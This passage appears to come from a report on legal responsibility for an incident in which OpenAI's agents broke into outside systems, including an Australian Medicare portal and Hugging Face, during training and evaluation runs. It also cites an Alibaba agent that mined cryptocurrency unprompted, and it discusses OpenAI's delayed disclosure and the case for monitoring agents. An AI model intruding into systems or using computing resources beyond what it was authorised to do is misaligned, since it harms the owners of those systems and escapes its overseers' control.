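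The case for carelessness is stronger. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and not locking its cage, although he told Tucker that he wasn't sure AI models were quite like that. The case depends on what OpenAI knew by 19 June. OpenAI didn't disclose another break-in by its systems, at the AI company Hugging Face, until July, so that disclosure alone can't show what it foresaw in June. But Alibaba researchers had already described an agent that mined cryptocurrency during training without being asked to, an example Krook cites. Unauthorised use of computers was therefore a known kind of risk, even if nobody could have foreseen that the Medicare portal would be involved.

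OpenAI found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Conduct that occurs in one run in 100 million would occur about ten times in every billion runs. This greatly strengthens the case for restricting what agents can reach and monitoring them as they work, though it doesn't show that OpenAI intended any of those intrusions. The failed attempt on the first agency was also a warning during the run, of the kind that Mukherjee and Chang would use as evidence.

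OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email the Australian agency until 10 September, a delay that had nothing to do with sampling. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company would face legal consequences, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*. There appears to have been no prosecution by early December, although the government had set up a taskforce and was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.
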